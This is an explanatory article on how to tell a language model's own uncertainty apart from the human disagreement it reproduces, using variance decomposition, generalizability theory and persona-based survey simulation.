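# Separating a language model's own uncertainty from the spread of human views it represents

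## What a spread of sampled answers can mean

A large language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a researcher asks a model a contested survey question, "Should the voting age be 16?", and accepts only "yes" or "no". The researcher does 100 independent runs with the same prompt and settings, and gets "yes" in 60 runs and "no" in 40.

When a model's sampled answers split 60 to 40, there are at least two possible explanations. The model may lack what it needs to settle on an answer, or it may reproduce a disagreement among the people whose writing it learned from. Either could produce the same split. The difference matters to social scientists who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, to developers who want one model to serve people with conflicting values, and to anyone who treats inconsistent answers as a warning of error. Generalizability theory, from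 educational measurement, offers a way to separate some of these sources of variation by dividing the variance of scores among the conditions under which researchers obtained them.

### From probabilities to answers

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. Software generates text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adding it to the text and repeating the process.

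The answer to a yes-or-no question can be a single token, and the distribution of answers is then a pair of probabilities. If these are 0.6 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no", 100 runs will return roughly 60 "yes" answers, with a standard error of about five percentage points, so a second batch could easily return 55 or 65. Where a developer exposes token probabilities, a researcher can read the pair directly. But many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The answer then depends on hundreds of earlier sampled tokens, and repeated runs are usually the only practical way to estimate its distribution.

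Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before sampling. The model computes a raw score z for each token, and the temperature T divides every score before the software converts scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

When there are two possible answers, sampling at temperature T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Odds of 60 to 40 in favor of "yes" become about 69 to 31 at a temperature of 0.5 and about 55 to 45 at a temperature of 2. At a temperature close to zero, every run returns "yes". A researcher can therefore change the split without changing the model's knowledge or the public's opinions.

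Raising the temperature adds little variation when a model strongly favors one answer. A temperature of 2, for example, only lowers a probability of 0.999 to about 0.97. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (Brousse and Radpour, 2026) reports an example of this in a comparison of 108 people with the model Llama 3.3 70B. Both rated, from 1 to 5, the ability of people described in short sentences containing "even" or "only". Human ratings of the "only" sentences averaged 4.31, while the model returned a 5 on every run, with 20 runs per prompt at a temperature of 1. In a follow-up on some of the items, the model's answers stayed highly stable from temperature 0 to 2. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) also reports far less variation in models than in people, at several temperatures.

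Brousse and Radpour conclude that variation across runs of one model is noise around a fixed judgment, whereas variation across people reflects real differences in interpretation. That is a fair account of a model with nearly all its probability on one rating, but it is less clearly right for a model split 60/40 between two ratings. Researchers also can't set the temperature on some newer models. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the setting as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7.

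A model's probabilities depend on how it was trained. Developers first produce a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The usual objective, cross-entropy, penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If 60% of writers continue a passage with "yes" and 40% with "no", the average penalty is smallest when the model assigns them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In *Position*, a roadmap for building models that serve people with differing values, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) see this as a reason to expect next-word training to preserve the proportions of the population that wrote the text. That population is people who write online, weighted by how much they write, so it doesn't closely match an electorate.

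Post-training turns a base model into an assistant by training it further on instructions, preferences or rewards. It gives no comparable incentive to preserve the proportions of different answers. If raters prefer "yes" on average, a model gets the most reward by answering "yes" every time, although developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the base model. Experiments are needed to measure how much post-training narrows the spread of answers in practice.

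### Two readings of one distribution

Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that researchers in language processing had been interpreting the same probabilities in two incompatible ways. A probability of 0.6 for "yes" can express confidence, meaning that "yes" has a 60% chance of being right. It can also describe human label variation, the real differences between people's answers to the same item, meaning that about 60% of some population would say "yes".

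If the spread is read as the model's confidence, researchers can test its calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities match how often it is correct. If a well-calibrated model makes 100 predictions with a probability of 0.9, about 90 of them should be correct. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Because it pools many questions, it doesn't show how well the model's confidence fits any one of them. If the spread is read as an estimate of human views, researchers collect many human answers to each question and measure how far the model's probabilities are from the human shares. One such measure is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, which runs from 0 (identical)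 to 1 (no answers in common).

The tests can give opposite results for the same output. For example, a model might assign 0.6 to "yes" and 0.4 to "no" on every question in two invented sets of ten, with its more likely answer counted as correct when it agrees with the human majority.

| | Set A: everyone says "yes" to six questions and "no" to four | Set B: people split 60/40 in favour of "yes" on all ten |
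|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer "yes" | 60% | 100% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.40 |
| Average total variation distance from human shares | 0.48 | 0 |

In set A the model is perfectly calibrated but poorly represents what people think about any given question. In set B it reproduces the public's views exactly, yet it counts as underconfident on the calibration test. Scoring against one randomly chosen person per question cannot distinguish the two sets, because the expected calibration error is then zero in both. This matters in practice because, as Baan and colleagues point out, most language datasets record only one human label per item.

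Baan and colleagues argue against using one distribution to represent both human variation and the model's own uncertainty, because standard training produces a single mapping from questions to probabilities, with no way to represent doubt about whether that mapping is correct. An even split between answers could therefore mean that all of them are plausible, or that nobody should trust the prediction. They would reserve the distribution for human variation and estimate the chance of error by other means, such as a separate component that predicts mistakes, or Bayesian methods that treat the model's parameters as uncertain too. They concede that testing a model for a property can be informative even if nobody designed the model to have it.

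Recent evidence from content moderation shows that a model's own uncertainty need not match the disagreement among people. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, audited a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The audit used 142,658 online comments, each with a known share of human raters who had found it toxic. The model's confidence had almost no correlation with human disagreement (−0.04), and the model was often most confident about the sarcastic and coded comments that divided the raters. Yet its confidence was the best signal for choosing which automatic decisions were risky enough to send to a person. The confidence scores of Perspective, Google's specialised toxicity classifier, did track human disagreement, but Perspective had been trained on the same collection of comments.

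### Ignorance and disagreement

Statisticians have long distinguished aleatoric uncertainty, which belongs to the process itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More information can reduce only the epistemic kind. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Before a fair coin lands, heads and tails are equally likely, and no ordinary information will improve the forecast. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary.

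Baan and colleagues classify model confidence as epistemic uncertainty and human disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty. Disagreement counts as aleatoric, even though people don't choose their views on the voting age at random, because more data would not remove it. Polling another 10,000 people would give a more precise estimate of the 60% share, but it would not make the public unanimous.

In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) separates two kinds of uncertainty in models that stand in for a pool of human experts. Aleatoric uncertainty is disagreement within the pool, and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of where the pool stands. A model that correctly predicts a divided pool has therefore made no error. Lail tested the idea on 500 three-sided dice of known bias, where a model predicted the rolls from a verbal description of each die. As Lail added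 actual rolls, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate stayed between 0.85 and 0.87, near its true value of 0.892. Dice are an easy case because their true probabilities are known exactly. On a set of sentence pairs with 100 human labels each, using the method to choose items for further labelling worked no better than simply picking those with the fewest labels.

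Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible also depends on what the analyst knows. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two overlapping classes that separate cleanly once a second feature is added, which removes uncertainty that had looked aleatoric. The same can happen with opinions. If half the population says "yes" 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the overall rate is 60%, but anyone who knows which half a respondent belongs to can predict the answer much better. It therefore matters whether a study fixes a perspective, meaning the standpoint of a person or group from which several answers come.

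Researchers disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, describe a learner that has ruled out all but two hypotheses, one on which the answer is certainly "yes" and one on which it is certainly "no". The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement among the surviving hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it is defined as the number of them.

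A more immediate difficulty arises with a single deployed model. The common formula, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, set out, starts from a collection of models that are all plausible given the training data:

total entropy = average entropy within each model + disagreement between models

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a 60/40 split it is 0.97 bits. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. If six of ten plausible models always answer "yes" and the other four always answer "no", the whole 0.97 bits is epistemic. With only one model, the second term is zero by construction, however many times the model is sampled. The formula then counts all the spread as aleatoric, even when, as Lin and colleagues stress, it reflects missing knowledge.

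*The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) varies the phrasing of the input, the model (through an ensemble of versions) and the sampling method, one at a time. The spread across phrasings roughly measures ambiguity, the spread across models missing knowledge, and the spread across sampling methods sampling randomness. None of these measures disagreement among people, so measuring that requires a separate experiment.

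### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether varied answers are desirable depends on the task. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) treats the same variation as error when a question has a factual answer and as a merit when the aim is to represent a diverse population. It also distinguishes diversity across responses from several views within one response. Sorensen and colleagues' three definitions of pluralism reflect this distinction.

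Under Overton pluralism, a single response sets out the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window" of politically acceptable ideas. A model that follows this approach might answer the voting-age question by saying, "Supporters argue that 16-year-olds work and pay tax, opponents doubt their maturity, and some people would lower the age for local elections only."

Under steerable pluralism, a model answers faithfully from a perspective it is asked to take. Given a persona prompt (an instruction to answer as a described person or group), it might reply as a voter who believes voting rights should begin at legal adulthood: "No, the vote should come at 18 with the other rights of an adult."

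Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer in the same proportion as a stated human population does. For example, if 60% of that population agrees with a statement, the model answers with a plain "Yes" in about 60 of 100 runs.

Of the three, only distributional pluralism requires answers to differ between runs of the same prompt. An Overton-pluralistic model could give the same balanced paragraph 100 times, and a steerable one could always answer "no" for one persona and "yes" for another. According to Sorensen and colleagues, each kind also carries a risk. Overton pluralism can create false balance, steerable pluralism can stereotype groups, and distributional pluralism requires choosing whose proportions to copy.

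A model that matches human proportions doesn't necessarily represent people's views, because other processes can produce the same split. A weighted coin, for example, would also return 60 "yes" in 100. Matching only the amount of spread is even weaker evidence that a model represents people's views. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (2026) compared models with experts who identified personal values in ethnographic research material. The spread of DeepSeek's answers across prompts was almost exactly the size of the experts' disagreement, but its average answers differed substantially from theirs, and so did the pattern of how much answers varied from one value to another.

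A model whose answers vary less may not have lost any of the views it learned. In *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025), a study of models as substitute survey respondents, GPT-4 gave highly uniform answers when asked what a man would think about abortion. When the researchers asked separately about many subgroups of men and weighted the results, the answers varied much more. They suggest that the model returns the most likely opinion each time, even when its training has supplied others. The added variety might instead come from stereotypes triggered by the subgroup labels, and only data from actual members of those groups could show which explanation is right. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) leaves open how closely models reflect the true distribution of human opinion.

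## What dividing the variance can and cannot identify

Very different respondents can produce the same split of 60% "yes" and 40% "no". The answers to the voting-age question might come from one undecided respondent who says "yes" with probability 0.6 each time. They might come from two firm camps, with 60% of perspectives always answering "yes" and 40% always answering "no". Or they might come from two leaning groups of equal size, like those in the earlier example, where one answers "yes" 90% of the time and the other 30%.

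If a researcher codes "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the variance of the answers (their average squared distance from the mean) depends only on the share of "yes". The undecided respondent, the firm camps and the leaning groups therefore all have the same variance, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. They differ in how much of that variance lies within each perspective and how much lies between perspectives.

### The law of total variance

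Let q be the chance that a given perspective answers "yes", and let m be the average of q over all perspectives, here 0.6. The distance between any answer and the overall mean has two parts:

answer − m = (answer − q) + (q − m)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each part plus twice their product. For any one perspective, the answers fall above and below q by amounts that cancel out, so the product averages zero. The two squares remain. Since the average squared distance of a yes-or-no answer from q is q(1 − q), the result is the law of total variance:

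variance of answers = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The variance within perspectives is the average of q(1 − q), and the perspective variance is the variance of q. For the leaning groups, the variance within perspectives is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.3 × 0.7, which is 0.15. Each group's q is 0.3 from the mean, so the perspective variance is 0.3², or 0.09.

| | Undecided respondent | Two firm camps | Two leaning groups |
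|---|---|---|---|
| Variance within perspectives | 0.24 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Variance between perspectives | 0 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Chance that two answers from the same perspective agree | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Chance that two answers agree when each comes from a perspective drawn at random | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

### Why a second answer is necessary

A researcher who collects one answer per perspective sees 60% "yes" in every column of the table, and so cannot tell which column produced the answers, however large the sample.

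A researcher can separate the perspective variance from the variance within perspectives by drawing two independent answers from each perspective. If each answer from a perspective is "yes" with probability q, the two agree with probability q² + (1 − q)² = 1 − 2q(1 − q). Averaged over perspectives, the agreement rate is one minus twice the variance within. The perspective variance is half the gap between the two agreement rates in the table, which for the leaning groups is (0.70 − 0.52) / 2 = 0.09.

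Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about X-ray scans in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Suppose a model gives each scan in a large set a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Every scan may be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast and half clearly not. With one doctor's label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If a second doctor independently labels the same scans, the two labels will disagree half the time if the scans are ambiguous and never if they are clear. A study of opinions likewise needs a second answer from the same perspective.

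*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends the idea to numerical predictions. A model trained on pairs of outcomes for the same input can measure its epistemic uncertainty from the correlation it predicts between them. A model trained on one outcome per input cannot do this without assumptions about how the data were generated. In the voting-age example, the correlation between paired answers is the perspective variance divided by the total variance. It is 0 for the undecided respondent, 0.375 for the leaning groups and 1 for the firm camps.

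Two answers per perspective are enough to estimate how much perspectives vary, but not how they are distributed. For example, suppose 22.5% of a population always say "yes", 15% always say "no" and the other 62.5% say "yes" with a probability of 0.6. This population has the same mean and perspective variance as the two leaning groups, so its pairs of answers agree equally often. A third answer per perspective helps only slightly to tell them apart. All three answers are "yes" 37.8% of the time for the leaning groups and 36.0% for the other population.

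*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) proves the general rule for a collection of biased coins. Flipping each coin t times gives information only about the first t moments of the biases, which are the averages of q, q² and so on up to qᵗ, where q is a coin's bias. Adding more coins gives no information about the higher moments. A study with two answers per perspective can therefore report a perspective variance with confidence, but its data can't show whether the disagreement is between two camps or consists of a broad middle with committed minorities.

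### Why repeated runs do not supply the pairs

A hundred runs of one prompt contain 4,950 pairs of answers, but these pairs can't be used to divide the variance because the runs share nothing except the prompt. If the model's answers reflect a mixture of perspectives, each run draws from the mixture again, so the pairs agree 52% of the time whether the mixture consists of firm camps, leaning groups or a single undecided respondent.

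*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives a toy example in which equal numbers of three types of author write an encyclopedia. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including propositions that contradict each other. Each article has a single author, who writes according to their own beliefs. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each with ten propositions, and trained a small neural network to predict the text without author labels.

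Articles sampled from the trained network contradicted one another, as the originals did, but the propositions within an article were consistent with one another. 31% of the sampled articles were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and the remaining 36% only with an O-type author. Andreas could also identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When he started the network from the average internal state of A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

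The network as a whole holds neither the A-type nor the B-type beliefs, and it starts each article with no particular author. The author becomes defined as the propositions accumulate, so propositions from the same article share a perspective. Someone who sampled only each article's opening proposition would find a mixture of claims and could not discover that the authors were consistent. Asking a model one question in each of 100 separate runs likewise can't show whether its answers within a run would be consistent.

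Andreas adds that real models infer who wrote a document much less cleanly than this, and sometimes contradict themselves within a document. But Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) point out in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that chatbots behave similarly in the game of 20 questions. A player asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The chatbot had not settled on an object before that reply, unless it had recorded one somewhere in its text.

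When a run's reply is a single word, the model draws one token from a set of probabilities rather than first choosing a perspective and then answering from it. A crowd split 60/40 between two answers and one person who wavers 60/40 between them therefore have the same distribution. They differ only when a second answer depends on the first.

The researcher therefore has to hold the perspective fixed in some other way, such as by using a persona prompt or asking several questions within one run, though neither is certain to work. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave a version of GPT-3.5 standard questionnaires on values after showing it irrelevant material. The opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles on different music genres significantly changed its scores on nine of ten personal values. Presenting a question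 as C++ code instead of chat lowered its score for benevolence. The model is old, but the result suggests that a perspective may depend on unrelated parts of the prompt.

### The vocabulary of generalizability theory

Real studies have sources of variation besides perspectives and runs, and generalizability theory extends the law of total variance to cover them. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out the theory in full in a 1972 book. In the standard account by Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, students write essays on several topics and several raters mark them. The students are the objects of measurement, whom the researcher wants to tell apart. Topics and raters are facets, the measurement conditions that the study varies. A student's universe score is the average mark they would get over all the topics and raters the researcher would accept as equally good.

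Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other, as when every rater marks every topic. A facet is nested if each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of another facet, as topics are when each rater marks a separate set of them. A facet is random if its conditions stand for a larger set, and fixed if the researcher cares only about the conditions in the study. Five raters hired from a large pool would usually be a random facet, but they are a fixed one if the same five will mark every future exam.

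In a study of a model's opinions, the perspectives are the objects of measurement, while items, wordings and runs are facets. Perspectives and items are crossed if every perspective answers every item. Wordings are nested within items, because a wording of a question about the voting age can't be used to ask about road tolls. Runs are nested within each combination of perspective, item and wording, because run 7 for one perspective is unrelated to run 7 for another.

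With p for perspective, i for item, w for wording and r for run, and a colon for "nested within", the model for a single answer is:

answer = mean + p + i + w:i + pi + pw:i + r:piw

Each term after the mean is a deviation that averages zero. If the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the total:

σ²(answer) = σ²(p) + σ²(i) + σ²(w:i) + σ²(pi) + σ²(pw:i) + σ²(r:piw)

| Variance component | What it measures | Invented example |
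|---|---|---|
| Perspective, σ²(p) | How far perspectives differ in their average answer across all items | One persona says "yes" to most proposals |
| Item, σ²(i) | How far items differ in the average answer they receive from everyone | Free school meals are more popular than a lower voting age |
| Wording, σ²(w:i) | How far a change of wording moves all perspectives together | "Giving 16-year-olds the vote" gets more support than "cutting the voting age" |
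| Perspective by item, σ²(pi) | How far a perspective's answer to an item departs from what its own average and the item's popularity predict | A student supports votes at 16 but opposes road tolls, while a pensioner takes the reverse view |
| Perspective by wording, σ²(pw:i) | How far a change of wording moves some perspectives more than others | The word "right" wins over a liberal persona but not a conservative one |
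| Run, σ²(r:piw) | How far answers vary when perspective, item and wording all stay the same | The same persona answers the same text with "yes" and then "no" |

If the researcher instead varies something that applies to every item, such as the order of the answer options, wording becomes a crossed facet. The wording component then divides into an effect common to all items and an effect specific to each item. The perspective-by-wording component divides the same way, which brings the total to eight components.

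This model fits yes-or-no answers even though they aren't normally distributed. *Reliability*, a chapter in a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, derives the division of variance from q, the chance of a positive answer in each cell (each combination of conditions). The derivation requires only that the researcher sample the objects of measurement and the items independently. The run component is then the average of q(1 − q) over all cells, as in the law of total variance.

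To estimate that component, a study needs at least two runs per cell. With only one, the estimated probability of "yes" in a cell is always 0 or 1, and the study can't distinguish a real perspective-by-item effect from chance. Even with many runs, the component can include more than sampling noise. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using the theory with language models, notes that it also absorbs any error the design leaves unexplained. An unannounced model update halfway through data collection could cause such error.

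The wording component depends on which prompts are admissible, a choice the tutorial calls "a substantive decision, not a technical one". *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires all versions of a prompt to measure the same thing, with the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring. "Should 16-year-olds have the vote?" and "Should children have the vote?" arguably fail that test, because a person could consistently answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other. The variance between them would then reflect different opinions on two questions rather than measurement error. *Hidden Measurement Error* also treats the model and its temperature as fixed, so a study that does the same describes only that model at that temperature.

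### Disagreement on an issue includes the interaction

Someone who wants to know how much perspectives disagree about the voting age has to add two of these components. With the item held constant, the item term is the same for everyone. Averaging over wordings and runs removes the terms that involve them. What still differs between perspectives is p + pi, so the perspective variance on an item is, on average over items:

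disagreement on an item = σ²(p) + σ²(pi)

In the table's example, the student and the pensioner each support the proposal that the other opposes. Their averages over the two items are identical, so σ²(p) is zero and their entire disagreement is in the interaction.

Ordinary testing treats that interaction as error. An examiner wants to know which student writes better in general, and a student who happens to shine on one topic makes the comparison less trustworthy. The usual measure of reliability for ranking people, the generalizability coefficient, therefore puts σ²(pi) with the noise. With one wording and one run per item, it is:

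σ²(p) / [σ²(p) + (σ²(pi) + σ²(r)) / number of items]

Each added item makes the interaction matter less. That helps an examiner, but it discards most of what someone studying public opinion wants to know. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, measured the interaction in survey data from 2,057 people who answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. They first removed each item's average answer, leaving only the differences between people. Of the remaining variance, 61.2% was stable across the two occasions and 38.8% was noise. The stable part consisted of 54.8 percentage points of person-by-item interaction and 6.4 points of general differences between people.

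With these figures, the formula gives a 50-item questionnaire a coefficient of about 0.77, which many testers would find acceptable. But the averages it reliably ranks reflect only about a tenth of the stable disagreement. If the researcher cares about one particular item and treats it as fixed, the interaction counts as signal instead of error, and the share of signal in a single answer is the full 61.2%. Lee and Harris describe this reclassification as part of the theory's design, in which "what constitutes error is a matter of definition" and the investigator chooses the definition.

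Adding σ²(p) and σ²(pi) also removes the arbitrary effect of which way opinion survey items are worded. If a researcher reverses half the items, so that "yes" means opposing the proposal, variance can move between the two components. Their sum stays the same, because reversing the coding of an item doesn't change how far people differ on it.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured this sum for a language model. They gave GPT-5-mini 1,000 personas, each with the attributes of one respondent to the European Social Survey, and asked each persona 15 questions in three independent runs. Because they analyzed each question separately, their between-persona variance combines the general and item-specific differences. It averaged 82.5% of the total variance, and the other 17.5% was between runs. Of the paired answers, 70.5% were identical. The between-persona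 share ranged from 64.5% for interest in politics to 94.7% for personal responsibility to reduce climate change.

These figures show that the persona, not chance, determined most of what the model answered. But the study used only one wording per question, so any perspective-by-wording effect counts as a difference between personas. The 17.5% is also hard to interpret as one imagined person's uncertainty, because a persona prompt describes a type of person. The same attributes explained only about 19% of the variance in the real respondents' answers, so people who fit one description hold many different views. Some of the run-to-run variance could therefore come from the model answering as different people of that type.

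### Categorical answers and entropy

Variance needs numbers, and answers such as "yes", "no" and "unsure" have no natural ones. Entropy needs only the probability of each answer, and the earlier formula for a collection of models works for perspectives too:

entropy of all answers = average entropy within perspectives + mutual information between answer and perspective

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the perspective reduces uncertainty about the answer, so it corresponds to perspective variance for numerical answers. The overall 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.971 bits. For the leaning groups, the 90/10 and 70/30 splits have entropies of 0.469 and 0.881 bits, which average 0.675, so the remaining 0.296 bits are between groups. All 0.971 bits are within-group for the undecided respondent and between-group for the firm camps.

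*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) shows how to add another facet by separating the effect of what a user means from the effect of how the user phrases it, with a remainder that neither explains. If we replace meanings with perspectives, the uncertainty about an answer to one item has three parts: the information gained from knowing the perspective, the further information gained from also knowing the wording, and the entropy that remains between runs. This division is coarser than the one for variance, because the wording part combines a wording's effect across all perspectives with its effect on particular ones.

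Entropy also needs more runs than variance. Suppose a researcher collects two answers from each perspective and calculates the entropy of each pair. A matching pair gives 0 bits and a mismatched pair gives 1 bit. If every perspective has the undecided respondent's 60/40 chances, pairs mismatch 48% of the time, so the average is 0.48 bits, about half the true value of 0.971. The missing 0.49 bits will look like disagreement between perspectives, even though the perspectives are identical. Variance avoids this problem because half the squared difference between two answers is an unbiased estimate of the variance within a perspective. Ahdritz and colleagues prove a related result, that two answers per case are enough when the measure of spread is 4q(1 − q), which is four times the variance, while entropy requires more answers per case as the desired precision rises.

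When the categories are unordered, the researcher can keep the advantage of pairs by using the chance that two answers differ, which for yes-or-no answers is twice the variance. The researcher compares this chance for answers from the same perspective with the chance for answers from randomly drawn perspectives, and this works for any number of categories.

### What variance misses on rating scales

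Many surveys ask for a rating from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Calculating a variance from these ratings treats the steps as equal, so moving from "neutral" to "agree" counts the same as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". *Reliability* considers this assumption usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly even steps, but warns that differences in how the scale is used can be mistaken for differences in views. For example, a persona that avoids the top category would appear to hold milder views.

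The chapter's alternative is a threshold model, which places each respondent on an unobserved continuous scale and estimates the cut points between adjacent categories. A reluctance to choose 5 then appears as a high final cut point, separate from the respondent's position. Fitting this model requires more data and assumptions than computing a variance.

Even when the steps between answers are equal, variance is a poor guide to polarization. Suppose half of one population chooses 2 and half chooses 4, while in another, 75% choose 3 and the rest divide evenly between 1 and 5. The first population is split between two opposing sides and most of the second is in the center, but both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. They have no answers in common, so the total variation distance between them is 1.

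Perspective variance also misses some differences between personas because it compares only their average answers. If one persona always chooses 3 and another alternates between 1 and 5, their averages are equal and the perspective variance is zero. Entropy captures this difference, since 1 of the 1.5 bits in the combined answers lies between the personas. But entropy doesn't account for the order of the categories. An even split between 1 and 5 has the same entropy as an even split between 3 and 4, even though the first reflects much stronger disagreement.

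Ahn and colleagues found that a model can get the shape of a distribution wrong in practice as well as in principle. For 133 survey items, they compared the skewness (lopsidedness) of people's answers with that of predictions from GPT-4.1, which was given detailed personas of the same people. The two correlated at only 0.40. The predictions were more tightly bunched, which could have contributed to the mismatch, so the researchers shifted and rescaled the human answers to match the predictions' mean and spread. The skewness of these adjusted answers still correlated at 0.75 with the original skewness. Narrowing alone therefore doesn't explain the mismatch, and a study of ratings needs to examine whole distributions as well as the variance components.

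### The design gives each component its meaning

The equations for dividing variance and entropy are the same whatever a study varies, so researchers attach opposite names to the same term. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compares plausible versions of a trained model and follows the usual convention of calling the average entropy within a version aleatoric. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) compares answers to several clarifications of an unclear question, and calls the average entropy within a clarification epistemic and the remainder aleatoric.

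Both choices make sense for their own designs, as *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Disagreement between trained models suggests that the training data did not determine the answer, while disagreement between interpretations of a question suggests that the question is ambiguous, which further training would not change.

The meaning of the 0.296 bits between the leaning groups depends on what the groups are. The figure would measure missing knowledge if they were two sets of trained models, ambiguity if they were two readings of an unclear question, and human label variation if they were real voters. If they were two persona prompts given to one model, it would measure how strongly the model's answers depend on the persona, which may not resemble any difference between people.

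The variance within perspectives is no easier to label. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) criticizes treating average entropy as an estimate of the true randomness in a process. Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin and treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The average entropy over those biases is about 0.72 bits. But the learner can infer only that the coin's entropy is between 0 and 1 bit, so the 0.72 figure comes from the learner's assumptions, not from the coin. Similarly, the variance between runs of a persona describes the model's output. A separate test is needed to tell whether that variance reflects ignorance, for instance about how a population divides.

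According to Ahdritz and colleagues, such a division reflects the world only if the model's predicted mixture of distributions matches the mixture that actually occurs among the cases the model treats alike. Checking this requires repeated, independent labels for each case. For a model that answers as personas, the equivalent evidence is repeated answers from real people who fit the descriptions.

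## Designing and running the study

Before collecting any answers, a researcher has to decide how to hold a perspective fixed while the model answers more than once. The three main methods are describing a person in the prompt, asking several questions in one conversation, and starting many separate runs from the same opening passage. All three can create differences between answers that are unrelated to perspective, so a study also needs controls.

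### Persona prompts

The simplest method is a persona prompt. Suchecki and Florès based each prompt on 31 attributes of one real survey respondent: country, nine personal circumstances such as age and education, and ratings of 21 personal values. They asked the model each question in a separate call, so no answer could influence another.

Persona prompts may lead a model to rely too heavily on whichever attribute resembles the question. Suchecki and Florès asked GPT-5-mini how much personal responsibility each of 14,000 personas felt to reduce climate change. The persona's rating of "caring for nature and the environment" accounted for 62% of the variance that the attributes could predict in the model's answers, compared with 25% in the real respondents' answers. When the researchers removed the three most influential attributes for each question in a smaller experiment, the personas explained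 about half as much variance, and the model relied more on a few of the remaining attributes.

Such cues can make the perspective variance too large or too small. On whether obedience is among the most important values for children to learn, the variance the attributes explained in GPT-5-mini's answers was greater than the total variance in the human answers. On interest in politics, 89% of the model's answers were "quite interested", and the attributes explained only about a quarter as much variance as they did in people's answers.

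In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three US surveys. The models' answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as people's answers, and party explained far more of their variance. A prompt that describes a strong Democrat may therefore hold the model to a party line rather than to one person's views.

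Common remedies are to raise the temperature, tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or add a life story. Bang and colleagues found that these weakened the correlations mainly by making each persona answer more randomly. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, two answers from the same persona fell on opposite sides of the scale 15% to 18% of the time. Real respondents who answered again ten days later switched sides only 8% of the time. Dividing the variance reveals this randomness because it raises the run component, whereas stable differences of opinion raise the perspective variance on each item. Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each persona lasting disagreements with its party on particular issues.

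### Several questions in one conversation

A researcher can instead ask a series of questions without describing anyone, and treat each conversation as one perspective. Andreas's toy network stayed consistent within an article, which gives some reason to expect this to work. Some survey simulators use this kind of consistency. *SCBO* (2026) puts several questions in one prompt so that later answers can draw on earlier ones, and *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) describes showing the model its previous answers as a natural way to capture how one person's answers relate to each other.

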